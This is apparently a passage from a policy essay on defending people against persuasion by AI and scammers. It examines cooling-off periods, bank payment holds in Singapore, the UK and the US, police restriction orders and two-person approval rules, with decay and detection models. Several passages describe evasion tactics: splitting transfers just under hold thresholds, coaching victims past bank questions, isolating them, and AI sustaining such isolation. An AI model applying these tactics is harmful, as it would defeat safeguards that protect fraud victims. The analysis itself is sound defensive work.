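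Experiments show that short delays can change decisions, though not always in the person's favour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that players who answered at once accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while players who had to wait about ten minutes accepted 60% to 80%. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large online version with a 24-hour delay. The delay reduced rejections of unfair offers when people were playing for tickets in a lottery with large prizes, but made no significant difference when they were playing for small amounts of cash.

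The responder's anger had been protecting him from a bad deal, at least as far as fairness goes, and the delay removed that protection. So whether a wait that calms people down works against a persuader depends on whether the persuader needed them excited. In their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. An evening to calm down hurts an AI that persuades people with facts and figures less than it hurts a salesman who relies on embarrassment.

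A wait gives people time to check those claims, but they have to do the checking themselves. It is most useful if someone else has a chance to get involved. A weekend's wait changes little for the retired woman with the supposedly hacked account if the sender has told her to keep the matter secret and she has no visitors.

The persuader can also use the waiting period. Fraudsters already keep victims on the phone while a payment is pending. A human salesman has to spend an evening on each repeat visit, but a chatbot can write to every customer each morning at almost no cost, answering any doubts that came up overnight. These messages could also renew the persuasive effect before it fades. A waiting period therefore protects people better when the institution can also interrupt contact.

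### How much fading a wait buys

In the experiments with GPT-4o, roughly 40% of the change in people's attitudes remained after a month. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, the fraction left after t days is 0.4^(t/30), which gives 97% after one day, 91% after three days and 65% after two weeks.

On these figures, the effect of persuasion fades very little during a short wait. With steady decay, the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured right after the chat would still be 11.8 points after three days. It would take about 19 days to fall to 7.3 points, the human persuaders' starting level.

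But steady decay can't be right over longer periods. After ten months, or about 300 days, the formula leaves 0.4^10, or 0.01%, of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 14%, so the decline must slow down at some point. At least two curves fit both the one-month and the ten-month figures. In one, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest fades steadily, so the fraction left is 0.14 + 0.86e^(−0.04t). In the other, fading slows gradually from the start, following (1 + t/5.4)^(−0.49).

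| Days after the conversation | Steady decay | 14% permanent, the remainder fades steadily | Fading slows gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 91% | 90% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| 14 | 65% | 63% | 53% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |

A three-day wait removes a tenth of the effect under one curve and a fifth under the other. The two measurements come from different AI models and topics, so the real curve could lie outside this range. Someone would have to measure attitudes after one, three and seven days to find out.

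One study measured a related effect after a week and found that it faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), 1,104 American Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes. For some, the bot played a typical Republican and discussed environmental policy. For the others, it debated whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then rated their warmth towards Republicans from 0 to 100. The chat with the "Republican" raised warmth by 9.75 points compared with the chat about pets.

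A week later, 924 of the participants rated their warmth again. The difference had shrunk to about one point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.5, so it may have vanished. Many people gave ratings at or near zero, which makes averages unreliable, so the researchers also compared participants' rank order. By that measure, about 21% of the effect remained. The researchers had planned the comparison of averages in advance, but the exact form of the rank analysis departed slightly from their plan.

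Even 21% is far below the 67% to 81% in the table for seven days. Feelings may fade faster than opinions about policy. The bot also wasn't instructed to persuade anyone, and the conversation lasted only five minutes. The result gives some hope that a week's wait would weaken a decision based on warmth towards a person or a cause, such as an impulsive gift. But a bank can't learn much from it about a customer who believes, for reasons she can list, that her account isn't safe.

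Another experiment in the same paper shows that a chatbot can influence a decision before its effect starts to fade. Immediately after a chat, participants chose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death, and they had to do what they chose. After five minutes with a bot that represented the other party, 67% chose to talk to the party member, compared with 61% after a chat about pets.

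### Handgun waits and deaths

The best field evidence on waiting periods comes from handgun sales in the US, where many states have at some time made buyers wait, typically for two to seven days. Luca and colleagues compared every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 with annual deaths. To cancel out nationwide trends, they took the change in death rates in states that introduced a wait and subtracted the change over the same years in states that didn't. They also adjusted for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age.

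Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Homicides without guns didn't change significantly, so people who couldn't get a gun at once apparently didn't kill by other means. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, but that result disappeared in analyses that included a separate long-term trend for each state. In some versions of the analysis, a rise in suicides by other methods partly offset the fall in gun suicides.

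States choose when to pass gun laws, and they may do so when violence is about to fall anyway. The federal Brady Act partly avoids this problem. From February 1994 to November 1998 it required a five-day wait, but only 19 states had to introduce a new one, because the others already had waits or could check buyers' backgrounds instantly. Luca and colleagues again found 17% fewer gun homicides, and 6% fewer gun suicides. The Act also introduced background checks, so they accounted for those separately.

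Ludwig and Cook studied the same law in 2000 and found a significant drop only in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. Luca and colleagues attribute the difference in results to better records of which states had waiting periods before the Act, and they classified 16 states differently. The correction is reasonable, but a result that depends on how researchers classify 16 states is less solid than one from a randomised experiment. Luca and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't account for everything that varied by state, such as policing and drug use.

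Later work supports some effect, though a smaller one on suicide. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, who estimate that waits reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for roughly half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would lower the total by about 2.5% if nobody switched to another method. The estimated 2% fall is close to that, so most of the people the wait stopped probably didn't switch.

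Arnold and Priestley also found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Nearer the border, a buyer could drive across and skip the wait. Online, a customer can skip a wait in seconds by opening an account with a company that doesn't have one.

RAND, a US research organisation, has reviewed this literature several times. After one update, its research team told Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funds the work, that there was moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. RAND calls evidence "moderate" when at least two studies find significant effects in the same direction and no equally strong study contradicts them. The final edition, which RAND (2026) published in January, draws on 207 studies of gun policy. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, attacks the review over its funding in *Billionaire-funded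 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*. Funding is a fair reason to check the underlying studies, but most of the group's complaint, at least about waiting periods, concerns the sponsor.

The gun results show that a delay of a few days, enforced by someone other than the buyer, can prevent irreversible acts across a whole country. They are much weaker evidence about persuasion, because most angry or suicidal buyers were not acting on another person's arguments, and nobody was sending them messages during the wait. Deaths probably fell because the buyers' emotions passed, or because the chance to use the gun did. A five-day wait might do less for someone whom an AI can keep persuading throughout it.

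### People who had already decided

A right of withdrawal costs sellers very little, largely because hardly anyone uses it. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said it had cost them nothing or almost nothing. A waiting period delays everyone who wants to act, and most of them have made up their minds without any improper pressure. A woman buying a gun because her ex-husband has threatened her may be in the most danger during a five-day wait.

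The cost of a waiting period depends heavily on what it delays. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, a 2009 Australian government study, puts the likely cost lowest in industries where delay matters little to either side and the rules are simple. A week's wait is a nuisance for someone joining a gym but can permanently harm someone who needs an urgent operation.

Mandatory waits before abortion show how large the burden can be when time matters. Utah required 72 hours between an information visit and the procedure. For *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (2016), Roberts and colleagues interviewed 309 women three weeks after that visit. By then 86% had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one. The study had no comparison group, so some of that 8% might have changed their minds without the wait. The women who went ahead waited about eight days on average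 after the visit, because clinics couldn't always see them as soon as the 72 hours were over. Many also reported extra costs or lost wages.

In 2015, Tennessee introduced a 48-hour waiting period for abortions that required an extra trip to the clinic. *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2021) compared Tennessee with other states and found that the share of abortions in the second trimester rose by more than half. These later abortions cost more and carry higher risks, so the rule left many women worse off without changing their decision.

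Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, compared abortion waiting periods across the United States. Laws that required two trips to a clinic reduced abortions by about 9% and raised births by about 1.5%, while waits that women could complete without a second trip had little effect. If time to reflect had changed many women's minds, both kinds of law should have reduced abortions. The second trip seems to have mattered more than the time to reflect, and it matters most to women who are poor or live far from a clinic.

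This supports the serious objection that whoever sets a waiting period can use it to obstruct. A legislator who wants fewer abortions, or fewer guns, can propose a pause for reflection, which sounds more reasonable than a ban. A phone company would likewise welcome a rule that made its customers wait two weeks before leaving for a competitor, and could defend the rule by truthfully saying that the competitor's AI sales agent is very persuasive. Parliamentary minorities also use delay to obstruct.

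Emergency exemptions make the rule less burdensome but easier to evade. One contractor in Sovern's survey told customers they could waive the right to cancel if they wanted work to start at once. A persuader will suggest an exemption to people it has convinced and coach them on what to write in the form. Exemptions are safer if someone who has not spoken to the persuader has to approve them, with a record that others can check.

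Much of the obstruction comes from features other than the delay itself. The waiting period can start with a phone call or an online request, so that nobody has to make an extra trip, and the institution can be ready to act on the day it ends. A legislator who opposes those changes probably wants the wait for some reason other than giving people time to reflect.

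## Holds on payments

A hold is a delay that a bank or broker puts on one transaction. A waiting period for gun purchases applies to every buyer, but a bank can delay only large or suspicious payments, so most honest customers don't have to wait. A person or an automated system has to choose which payments to delay, and a persuader can try to make the payment he wants look ordinary.

### Payments the victim makes herself

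Passwords, fingerprints and codes sent to a phone help a bank check that the person giving an order is the account holder. They stop many thieves who have stolen a login, but they don't protect a retired woman when a caller convinces her that her savings are in danger. She makes the transfer herself, and would truthfully confirm it if the bank called to ask.

British regulators call this an authorised push payment scam, because the victim tells her bank to "push" the money to the fraudster. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, counted about 34,700 such payments a month at 20 banks and payment firms between October 2024 and June 2025, including only those that customers reported within three months. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) found that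 "self-effected transfers" made up 80.8% of scam reports in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. In most cases the scammers never gained direct control of the victim's account.

Getting the money back is hard because fraudsters quickly move it through other people's accounts. Singapore's police froze about S$97.7 million in scammers' accounts and cryptocurrency wallets in the same half-year, while victims lost S$410.6 million.

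### Singapore's 24-hour hold

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes a hold that all of Singapore's major retail banks have applied since that date. It covers current and savings accounts with a balance of at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700). If a payment ordered in the bank's app or on its website would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either holds the payment for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank then treats every later payment out of the account the same way.

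Suppose the retired woman has S$80,000 and the caller wants all of it. At 10:00 she sends him S$30,000, which goes through because it is only 37.5% of her balance. At 10:20 she orders another S$15,000, which brings the total to 56%, and the bank holds this second payment until 10:20 the next day. The app notifies her at once and shows her how to cancel. If she does nothing, the bank sends the money when the hold ends. If her bank rejects such payments instead of holding them, she has to verify the payment and order it again.

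The banks exempt regular standing orders, recurring direct debits and payments to billers registered with them. The rule doesn't cover cash withdrawals at branches or cash machines. Customers can't opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. To make a payment sooner, customers have to verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. OCBC customers do this at the bank's cash machines, using their card and PIN.

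This exception path works well against a thief who has tricked a customer into typing her login details into a fake website, because he doesn't have her card. It gives less protection when a caller has persuaded the customer to make the payment herself. She has the card and knows the PIN, so he only has to send her to the nearest machine. Even a joint account doesn't help much, because at OCBC the person who ordered the payment can release it early without the other account holder's agreement.

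The rule's thresholds also leave room for workarounds. Kelvin Law of Nanyang Business School told CNA (*Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*) that he expected people to transfer just under the limit, say 49%. If the woman sends 49% of her S$80,000 on Monday, S$40,800 remains, which is too little for the rule to apply on Tuesday. On a literal reading, someone could empty any account holding less than about S$98,000 in two days this way. Larger balances would take a few more days. Banks also hold payments for other reasons, and they don't publish all of them, so their other checks are harder to plan around.

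So the rule almost guarantees that someone with only a stolen login can't quickly empty a large account. If the customer wants to send the money, though, it ensures at most a day's delay on part of it.

### Holds that depend on suspicion

Since 30 October 2024, British law has allowed a bank to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the requirements. If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and tell her about the delay and the reason for it. It then has until the end of Friday to pay or refuse.

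"Reasonable grounds" means more than speculation, and an unusual payment isn't automatically suspicious. The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the bank receiving the money, and it must pay as soon as it has established that it should. The Singapore rule gives the customer a day to think, whereas the British one gives the bank a few days to investigate. The British delay covers only sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts, so it leaves out transfers abroad and most card payments.

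Some commenters on the draft guidance pointed out that if a bank refuses a payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank. They asked the FCA to confirm that a bank may use the delay to talk the customer out of paying, and the FCA agreed that nothing in the delay rules prevents this. The bank then has up to four days to change the mind of someone the fraudster has already persuaded. It has one advantage, since it may know things about the receiving account that the customer doesn't.

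American brokers can hold payments for much longer. FINRA, the private body that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a rule to protect "specified adults", meaning anyone aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whom the broker reasonably believes to be impaired. Under this rule, Rule 2165, a broker who reasonably suspects exploitation may hold a withdrawal for 15 business days, extend the hold to 25, and add another 30 after reporting the matter to a regulator or court. The rule originally covered only withdrawals. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) extended it to trades, so a broker can now stop a client from selling her shares as well as from withdrawing the money.

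In August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve longer holds for these clients and a new Rule 2166, which would allow a short hold, called a "speed bump", for clients of any age. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that FINRA had first suggested five business days for the speed bump, but firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate and reach the client. The longer holds are a response to how slowly the authorities work. An association of adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of older people, told FINRA that financial cases can take more than a year. FINRA's filing page (2026) still listed both changes as proposals in early September.

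| Rule | Which payments | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's banks | Online payments that take more than half of a balance of S$50,000 or more within 24 hours | 24 hours |
| UK delay power | Payments the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect | End of the fourth business day |
| US Rule 2165 | Withdrawals and trades by older or impaired clients, on reasonable belief of exploitation | 55 business days |
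| US Rule 2165, as proposed | The same | 145 business days |
| US Rule 2166, as proposed | Withdrawals and trades by any adult, on reasonable belief of fraud | 10 business days |

The British and American rules allow banks to hold suspicious payments but don't require them to, so how well the rules protect people depends on how much each bank wants to stop fraud.

### When the victim won't believe it

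Some victims go on paying after their bank, their children and the police have all told them that they are dealing with a criminal. To stop such payments, a Singapore law in force since 1 July 2025 lets the police issue restriction orders. These require banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash-machine access and credit if there is compelling evidence that she is about to send money to a scammer, even willingly. An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, for a total of about six months. She can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*.

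Sun Xueling, the minister who took the law through parliament, called the order a last resort and said the law would "buy the police more time" to convince the victim, with the family's help. TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts* reports that she cited a 64-year-old woman who had given S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

The police have used the power sparingly. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, two had run out after the fifth extension, and the police had lifted one because they judged that the person was no longer likely to pay the scammer. By 30 June the total had reached 18, while the country had 16,821 reported scams in the first half of 2026.

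Victims under an order can apply to the police for money. Ten of the first 12 did so for daily expenses, and the police approved the requests. One MP asked whether banks could instead let regular bill payments continue or set a spending limit. The ministry replied that banks would have to change their systems significantly, and it has decided not to prioritize this.

Of all the payment rules here, this one depends least on what the victim believes. It is also the most intrusive, as Jamus Lim, an opposition MP who supported the law, told parliament. Freezing a competent adult's money because the state thinks she is making a mistake would usually be hard to defend. It is easier to defend here because the mistake concerns a fact, and the police can often find out whether the lover exists. A power to block purchases that officials merely thought foolish would not be limited to mistakes of fact.

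### Detection within the hold

A determined thief can eventually open any safe, so makers rate safes by how long they resist his tools. In the 1990s, the American security writer Winn Schwartau turned this into a general rule that protection time must exceed detection time plus response time. A safe that resists for 30 minutes is good enough if an alarm sounds after one minute and guards arrive ten minutes later, but not if nobody checks on it until morning.

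For a payment, the protection time is the length of the hold. Detection ends when someone realises that the payment is a scam, and response ends when the payment is cancelled. A persuader's influence fades little in a single day, so a short hold has to work mostly by giving someone time to detect the scam.

Suppose that victims, or the people around them, take 48 hours on average to see through a scam, and that their chance of doing so in the next hour is always the same. The share who have seen through it after t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/48), so a 24-hour hold stops 39% of the scams and a 72-hour hold stops 78%. Each extra day stops fewer scams, with 24 in 100 stopped on the second day and about 14 on the third. If the victim also needs four hours to reach her bank and cancel, only the first 20 hours of a 24-hour hold count, and it stops 34%.

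In this formula, the share of scams a bank catches depends only on the ratio of the hold to the average detection time. A bank that lengthens its hold from 24 hours to 96 raises that share from 39% to 86%. Cutting the average detection time from 48 hours to 12 has the same effect without making honest customers wait longer. This is a reason to spend money on finding scams rather than lengthen holds. Singapore's police have some evidence that outsiders can speed up detection. In three operations in the first half of 2026, they and partner banks sent text messages to more than 9,180 people whom they had identified as victims, and the police estimate that this saved the victims more than S$99.5 million.

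The 48 hours and the constant chance are both assumptions for the example. In real scams, the time victims take to notice varies widely. The owner of a hijacked account may notice within minutes, while someone in a fake investment scheme may suspect nothing for months, until she tries to withdraw her imaginary profits. A three-day hold does almost nothing against the second kind of scam unless the bank detects the fraud itself.

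### Honest payments in the queue

Scams are rare, so most held payments are honest. The UK evaluation put scam losses at £116 for every £1 million that customers sent after October 2024. At that rate, a bank handling a million payments would see 116 scams, though the share by number may differ somewhat from the share by value. If its software flagged 70% of the scams and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments, which would be a good result, the bank would hold 81 scams and about 10,000 honest payments, or 123 honest payments for each scam.

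Holding a scam payment doesn't always stop the scam. With the detection curve above, a 24-hour hold stops about 32 of the 81 scams held, so the bank delays 313 honest payments for every scam it stops. A 72-hour hold stops 63, which lowers that figure to about 159. But each honest customer waits three times as long, so the total waiting time per scam stopped rises from about 7,500 hours to 11,400. Flagging fewer honest payments helps more than lengthening the hold. If the software wrongly flagged only one honest payment in a thousand, the 24-hour hold would delay about 31 honest payments per scam stopped.

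Singapore's rule covers only sudden, large outflows, which makes a held payment more likely to be a scam. But many honest customers make such payments too, for example to buy a flat or a car. Some wrote to The Straits Times to complain, one about a hold on a transfer to his own account at another bank. According to Fintech News Singapore, the banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, replied that a bank can't confirm who owns an account elsewhere and that scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts before spreading it further.

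A month after the rule began, Chor (2025) asked nine of the newspaper's readers about it for *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise*. Eight either hadn't moved that much money or didn't mind. The ninth, a business owner, had wanted to transfer S$300,000 and had to do it twice. He suggested letting customers opt out if they agreed to cover the bank's losses. A persuaded victim would agree to that too, even though it sounds fair. Another customer, who runs a financial education company, said he would keep his transfers under the limit and spread them over several days. He has a good reason to do so, but a scammer's victim could avoid the hold in the same way.

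In New Zealand, a customer asked his bank to transfer $500,000 to buy gold, and the bank refused because it suspected a scam. He complained that the exchange rate had moved during the delay and made the gold more expensive. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme did not uphold the complaint because the bank was entitled to check the risk first. He accepted $1,500 that the bank offered for explaining the delay badly. Similarly, under British rules, a bank that delays a payment has to cover interest and late fees that result directly, but it doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment.

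This seems about right for an occasional mistake, though it means honest customers bear some of the burden of protecting others. The head of the ASA, a trade group for American securities firms, raised this concern about FINRA's plans, writing that firms should be able to intervene without "months-long freezes" for investors who had done nothing wrong. FINRA's proposed 145 business days come to almost seven months, which is a long time for a 70-year-old to wait for her own money if the broker was wrong.

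### What happened to the losses

Frontier Economics found that authorised scam losses in the UK were about £73 million a year, or 21%, lower in October 2024 to June 2025 than in April to December 2023. The evaluation attributes the fall mainly to a separate policy, which since 7 October 2024 has required British banks to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 each. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%, and to 97% for claims within the scheme's scope, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The banks with the highest fraud rates beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if the prospect of paying refunds had pushed them to act.

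The power to delay payments came into force 23 days after the refund scheme, so comparing the two periods can't separate their effects. The two may well work together, because a bank that has to refund the victim has a strong reason to use its power to hold payments. Some of the fall in domestic losses may also have come from fraud moving elsewhere. Losses on payments to accounts abroad, which the refund scheme doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year, more than half the size of the domestic fall.

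The best study of holds themselves comes from the United States. In 2016 the association of state securities regulators drafted a model law that lets financial firms report suspected exploitation of older clients, contact someone the client trusts and pause suspicious withdrawals. By 2020, 30 states had adopted some version of it, according to Rice Business' *front line against elder financial abuse*. They did so in different years, so researchers could compare counties where the law already applied with counties where it didn't yet.

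*Deputization*, an early version by Carlin, Umar and Yi (2020), found 4% to 6% fewer suspected cases of elder financial abuse. Their 2022 version, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, found that financial professionals sent fewer reports to the US Treasury and that the FBI recorded fewer financial crimes against older people. The effect was stronger for large sums and where older people were more isolated. Another draft by Carlin and colleagues found a drop of 0.3 cases a month per county in the second year after adoption and 0.6 in the fourth.

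These results are more convincing because the FBI's figures don't depend on how eagerly brokers write reports. The drop in those reports is also striking, since a law that encourages brokers to look for abuse might be expected to produce more of them. But one of the researchers, Tarik Umar, stressed in Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* that the results are relative, meaning that cases grew more slowly in the adopting states than in states without the law. The law also combines the hold with the right to call a daughter or a friend. If most of the benefit comes from the call, a state that copied only the delay would get much less.

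Singapore police report that scam losses fell 17.9%, from S$500.2 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. That probably overstates the improvement. A year earlier, the police had put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, and the figure has since risen, perhaps because victims reported late. If the 2026 figure rises in the same way, the true fall is closer to 10%. It is also unclear whether losses fell after the hold began. The Straits Times' *New anti-scam laws target Carousell, TikTok account mules* gives S$913.1 million for the whole of 2025, so victims lost either S$413 million or S$457 million in the second half, depending on which first-half figure is subtracted.

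Singapore introduced other measures at the same time, including caning for convicted scammers, a limit on how many SIM cards one person can hold, and orders for Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonators. The hold can't have affected most cases, because it applies only when more than S$25,000 leaves an account within a day and 78% of victims lost less than S$10,000.

Losses to phishing, in which the thief usually steals login or card details, fell by two-thirds, from S$30.0 million to S$9.6 million, though the number of cases fell by only 18%. Losses to investment scams, in which victims may believe the story for months, fell by just 5%. The time rule predicts this pattern, because a phishing victim doesn't want the payment to go through and can cancel it as soon as she sees the alert. But losses to job scams also fell by 45%, even though the average job scam, at about S$15,500,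 is too small to trigger the hold. Other measures must have had large effects, and they probably caused some of the fall in phishing losses.

### Keeping the victim away from everyone else

Fraudsters have responded to holds partly by avoiding the banks' apps. Singapore's police describe victims who hand cash, gold or luxury watches to a courier, or give him their bank card and PIN. The police and banks now train staff at branches and gold dealers to look out for such customers. Other fraudsters use the wait to coach victims. Goh Pei Ming, a Singaporean minister, said in September 2026 that scammers had taught victims how to answer bank staff to get past their checks, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *反诈新法赋予警方限制账户权力 涉案者仍可提款应付日常开支*. A bank's questions help only if the customer answers them honestly, and she may not if she believes the clerk is working with the thieves.

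Scammers' most effective response to a payment hold is to isolate the victim. In India, callers posing as police or customs officers tell people that they are under "digital arrest" for money laundering. They keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days, and forbid her to leave the room or talk to her family while she moves her savings. Similar gangs in South Korea have posed as prosecutors and told victims to check into a motel alone and stay there until the "investigation" is over. A 24-hour hold does little to stop a caller who plans to keep the victim isolated for three days.

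Isolation delays detection so much that the length of the hold no longer matters. If half of all victims are so isolated that they never see through the scam while it lasts, and the other half follow the 48-hour curve, a 24-hour hold stops 20% of scams and a 72-hour hold stops 39%. No hold can stop more than 50%, even if it lasts a month.

Isolating someone for days is currently expensive because a gang needs callers who can work in shifts, stay in character and answer the victim's doubts at any hour. An AI that can keep up a convincing voice or video call would remove most of that cost, so banks shouldn't assume that long isolation will continue to affect only a few victims.

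A hold can still give someone outside the call time to notice, provided that person hears about the payment. FINRA asks brokers to collect the name of a trusted contact for each client. A 2024 survey that its filing cites found that 42% of American investors had given one, and nearly half of the rest said they would if asked. Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund, goes further. Since 2026, members have been able to name up to two people who automatically receive copies of notifications about important transactions. A daughter named this way would learn of a withdrawal even if her mother had promised a scammer posing as a police officer not to tell her. She would still have to read the message and reach her mother or the fund before the money moves.

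## Separation of duties and two-person rules

A hold gives someone outside the conversation time to notice a scam, but it doesn't require anyone to check. If a daughter misses the message about her mother's transfer, the money goes out when the hold ends. Under a two-person rule, the money doesn't go out until a second authorised person approves the payment.

Separation of duties splits a task into steps and stops any one person from performing them all. When a company buys a machine, for example, one employee orders it, another signs for the delivery, and a third in accounts pays the invoice, each seeing different documents. Under a two-person rule, two people approve or carry out the same act, such as opening a vault, and they usually see the same information.

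Separated duties are harder for a persuader to get past than a two-person rule, under which he needs two people to believe the same story. To get a company with separated duties to pay for a machine that doesn't exist, he needs a false order and a false delivery record as well as a convinced accountant.

### A payment and a missile

Most banks use software that splits each payment between a "maker" and a "checker". Suppose a clerk receives an invoice for £40,000. She enters the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and the software stores the payment as pending under her login. Her manager compares it with the invoice and approves it or sends it back. The software won't accept an approval from the login that created the payment, so a fraudster who has convinced only the clerk can't get it released. But if the clerk can still change the account number after her manager has approved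 the payment, the fraudster can have her submit a genuine payment and redirect it once it is approved. A well-designed system cancels the approval whenever anyone edits the payment.

American Minuteman nuclear missile crews work under a stricter version. When a launch order arrives, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. If both agree that the order is genuine, each puts a launch key into a separate slot on the control panel, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also verify the order and turn its keys.

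Under the missile rule, an officer who has persuaded himself, or been persuaded by someone else, that he must launch physically can't do it alone. The payment rule is weaker because it relies on logins, and a checker who goes on holiday may leave her password with the maker, who could then do both jobs.

Both rules cover only some of the steps that lead to the act. The missile officers check that an order is genuine but are not asked to judge whether it is wise. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so the rule in the silo does not protect against someone who persuades the president. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Companies have the same gap if the chief executive can send money without a checker or tell the checker to approve quickly.

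### Early statements in computing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed a principle they called "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on how to design secure computers. They argued that a mechanism needing two keys is safer than one needing a single key, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. The principle therefore covered deception, although they were mostly thinking about who could read files.

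In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson observed that military systems mainly kept information secret, whereas companies mainly need accurate records. A computer can't directly check whether a machine has arrived at the warehouse. But if different people record the order, delivery, invoice and payment, the records should match reality unless those people conspire. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that people who want to conspire can't count on working together.

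Separation of duties was designed to stop dishonest employees, who have to find each other and agree on a plan. A persuader can get the same result from honest employees by convincing all of them of the same lie, without any of them conspiring. Selecting the employees at random helps only if the persuader can't find out who was selected.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose a persuader can fool any one employee with probability p, and any employee who is fooled approves the payment. If the maker and the checker judge independently, the persuader fools both with probability p × p. If p is 20%, requiring both approvals cuts the attack's success rate from 20% to 4%.

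People in the same office seldom judge that separately. The correlation r measures how far their mistakes go together. It is 0 when the maker's mistake tells you nothing about the checker's, and 1 when they always fall for the same attacks. The persuader then fools both with probability

p² + r·p(1−p)

The p² is the chance if the two outcomes are independent. The other term is their covariance, which for two yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability equals r·p(1−p). The result is the same as if the checker copied the maker in a share r of attacks and judged independently in the rest, because r·p + (1−r)·p² rearranges to the same formula.

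| Chance of fooling one person alone | Both fooled, r = 0 | Both fooled, r = 0.5 | Both fooled, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

In the 20% row, a correlation of 0.5 triples the persuader's chance of persuading both people, from 4% to 12%. Once he has persuaded the maker, his chance of persuading the checker is p + r(1−p), or 60%. At a correlation of 1, the checker adds no protection.

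A two-person rule prevents any one person from sending the payment alone, however persuasive an AI is. But the rule relies on people's own resistance to persuasion, so it can't do much if they have hardly any. In the bottom row of the table, where the persuader fools nine people in ten, even a fully independent checker stops only about one in ten of the payments the maker lets through. No experiment has shown an AI that fools nine employees in ten into sending money, so real offices are probably somewhere higher in the table.

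Adding approvers helps less than making them more independent. If two approvers have a correlation of 0.5 and the company adds a third who copies just as often, the persuader's chance of success falls from 12% to 10.4%. No number of extra approvers brings it below 10%, because in half of all attacks everyone follows the maker. With only two approvers and a correlation of 0.1, the chance is 5.6%.

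### The price of a second opinion

A checker also refuses some honest requests. If two people each wrongly and independently refuse 5% of them, together they refuse 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if a lower and a higher office both accept it, with what they called a polyarchy, in which either of two offices can accept it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. With the figures above, two approvers who must both agree pay 4% of fraudulent requests and refuse 9.75% of honest ones. If either can approve alone, they pay 36% of fraudulent requests and refuse only 0.25% of honest ones. Which arrangement is better depends on how many requests are bad and how much each kind of mistake costs.

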